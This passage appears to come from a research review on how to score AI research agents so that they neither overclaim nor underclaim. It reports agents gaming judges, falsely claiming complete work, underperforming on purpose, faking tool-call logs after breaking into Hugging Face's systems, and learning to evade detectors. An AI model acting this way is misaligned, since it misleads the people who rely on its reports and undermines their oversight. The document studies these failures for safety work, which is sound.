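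The team tested this with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at detecting broken rules during training. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising and ended near 100%. In Barak and colleagues' example, the model confesses that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words.

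A later analysis tested the model on several kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered, and compared its confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit this outright and less likely to say it was unsure. Little changed when it had behaved well. The results varied between tests, and they looked worse after training on one test that gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

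For research agents, confessions should work best on false statements about the work itself. If an agent ran one seed but reported five, it has the evidence that its report is false and can easily say so. But it can't confess to misreading its results if it hasn't noticed the mistake, and Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had knowingly broken a rule. They also warn that a model may answer the questions people ask but leave out problems nobody asked about. A confession that admits a small fault but omits a serious one can be as hard to check as the paper.

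A confession doesn't reduce the model's reward for overclaiming, but it lets the reader correct the paper or leave it out of a safety assessment. If the developer also lowered the paper's score after each admission, the agent would be rewarded for keeping quiet. Developers could create the same pressure less visibly by keeping the versions of an agent that confessed to the fewest faults. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further in separating honest reporting from the model's main task. It trains the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during that task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does it.

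Rewarding models for admitting gaps in the main answer is harder. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the logs to see which files the agents had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line of it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unread. They claimed a full review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

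OpenAI had already tried to reduce such behaviour. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company reported training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that, which misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs, counting both false claims and silence. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the training had no effect, because the researchers had no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and their tasks were long and tedious rather than impossible. They also designed the tasks to bring out the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

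Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may give a lower rating to a report that admits a gap than to one that claims to be complete, so that training penalizes the admission. Rewarding admissions more would correct this but could encourage agents to stop early. If finished work earns ten points and an honest "I did not finish" earns five, an agent with less than an even chance of finishing does better by stopping and admitting it.

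### Failing or capping an unsupported paper

Many rubrics add up points for novelty, methods, writing and evidence, so a paper can make up for an unsupported conclusion with good marks elsewhere. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has a judge decide whether the evidence supports each required claim and compares the verdicts with what the agent reported. But those verdicts don't enter the score, so an agent loses no points for claiming more than it achieved.

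A slightly stricter approach is to deduct a fixed number of points. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system that writes psychiatric treatment guides, uses a rubric that deducts 10 points for confident claims about treatments or mechanisms that neither cite a source nor otherwise refer to evidence. A guide that would otherwise score 95 still scores 85, above the 80 needed for the top grade (which also requires 75 on a second score). The deduction stays at 10 points however many such claims the guide makes.

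A cap sets a maximum score for any paper whose main claim lacks support. Suppose overclaiming adds 8 points to a paper's score and a judge detects it 40% of the time. By the inequality, the penalty must exceed 12 points to deter overclaiming, so a deduction of 10 is too small. A cap of 40 would take 35 points from a paper that deserves 75, which is enough, but only 5 from a paper that deserves 45. The cap would therefore fail to deter the agents with the weakest results, which have the most reason to exaggerate. A cap of zero would avoid this problem.

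*Into the Unknown* comes close to capping a paper's score at zero, because good science can't make up for a failed integrity question. Most papers failed even though Lee and colleagues had told the agents the rules, so announcing a strict rule isn't enough to prevent failures. But this result is weak evidence about whether the rule would work as a penalty, because the verdict came after the agents had finished and had no effect on their training.

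Strict caps also make false alarms more harmful. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built left most results uncertified, including many correct ones. A developer who capped every paper with an uncertified number would punish accurate agents along with careless ones. It would be safer to cap a paper only when the record contradicts its main claim, and to send doubtful cases to a person.

Software can also stop the agent from writing an unsupported claim. *EviGraph* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a map of its project, linking each claim to a finding, an experiment and a hypothesis. When a link is missing or a claim doesn't match its result, the system goes back to the earliest weak point and redoes the work that depends on it. It writes the paper only once every remaining claim has a checked chain of evidence. On two benchmarks, its rate of supported claims was about 40%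 higher than the best competing agent's. The system checks its own evidence chains, so those checks still need outside review.

### Hedging, filler and underclaiming

The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty for unsupported claims is to claim less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to reduce their errors by giving answers that were too short or vague to be useful. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's barely increased the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did increase it, but made the answers somewhat less accurate.

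*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found a similar problem with a strict reward that required a source to support everything in an answer. Answers became much shorter early in training, and some models drifted towards refusing to answer. The paper's alternative reward gives half the weight to support from sources, 40% to covering what the question calls for and 10% to relevance, so one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for the rest. For a research paper, the coverage part could require the main result, the size of the effect, the number of runs and any failed tests, so that an agent couldn't satisfy the rubric with a page of caveats.

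The psychiatry rubric in *Brain AI Scientist* penalises caution. It counts hedges, such as statements that something is unspecified or needs a clinician's review, and deducts 3 points for ten, 6 for twenty and 8 for thirty. A guide that proposes no concrete treatment loses another 4. These penalties can total 12 points, more than the 10 for an unsupported claim, so an agent unsure of the evidence could score higher by inventing a confident recommendation. The rubric also penalises necessary caveats as much as empty ones.

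Underclaiming means stating less than the evidence supports, and in safety research it can do as much harm as overclaiming. If the invented team's model still deceives users in 24% of answers, reporting that it "may occasionally be inaccurate" hides a serious problem. A general penalty for strong claims would encourage this kind of wording. The team should say plainly that deception remains, while being cautious about claiming that its method works.

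Developers can choose whether training penalises overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. Tan and colleagues built a range of confidence rewards that did one or the other, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. For a safety assessment, a developer could more heavily penalise overconfidence in "this model is safe" and underconfidence in "this test found a danger". But the agent would then no longer report its best estimate, and a reader who didn't know about the adjustment could misread the probabilities.

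### When the writer learns the check

An agent trained against a detector learns to produce whatever the detector accepts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on how many claims in an answer have support. The reward rose when a model added true statements that had nothing to do with the question. Every method that wrote at length produced such filler in about two-fifths of its long answers. A research agent could raise its score the same way, by surrounding one doubtful conclusion with twenty trivial but well-supported claims. A score based only on the main claim of the agent's paper would be harder to inflate this way.

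An AI agent can also fake the records that a detector relies on. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, into one such incident. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. If an agent can write to its own logs, comparing its paper with those logs may only confirm that the two agree, even if both are false. The software that runs the agent's commands should therefore keep the record somewhere the agent can't edit.

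*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that research agents adapt to repeated feedback from an evaluator, and it recommends keeping the metrics and some of the checks outside the agents' control. Detailed feedback helps an honest agent correct its errors but teaches a less honest one which errors the detector catches. A developer could train with one detector and keep another for occasional tests, as researchers do with held-out benchmarks. If the first detector flags fewer overclaims over time and the second flags as many as before, the agent has learned to evade the first.

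### Conclusions that nobody can score

Most of these tools work only if someone eventually finds out whether a claim was true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a football referee who earns a reward for each correct decision, as judged by an infallible video review after the match. The referee does best by always calling what he believes happened, even though he will sometimes be wrong. This incentive can survive random mistakes by the reviewer, but if the reviewer always makes the same mistake, the referee gains by making it too. Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to make such consistent mistakes when judging many alignment questions.

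When a check is expensive, developers can apply it to a random sample of papers. Suppose they repeat the experiments in 5% of papers and detect four in five of the overclaims there. They would then detect 4% of all overclaims, so the penalty must exceed 24 times the gain to deter overclaiming. Developers can set a penalty that large in training, but the model would receive it so rarely that it might learn slowly, and each false alarm would heavily penalize an honest paper. Checking more of the papers that inform major decisions would allow smaller penalties.

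Sampling does not help with a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users after release". If the claim is false, the developer may find out only after the harm, or never. A developer can score an agent's related predictions that do resolve, such as how the model will perform on a new audit next week. But inferring the model's behaviour after release from the audit still takes judgement, and an agent with an excellent record on audits could be badly overconfident about that inference. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the error in stated confidence was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, even though the unfamiliar questions had known answers.
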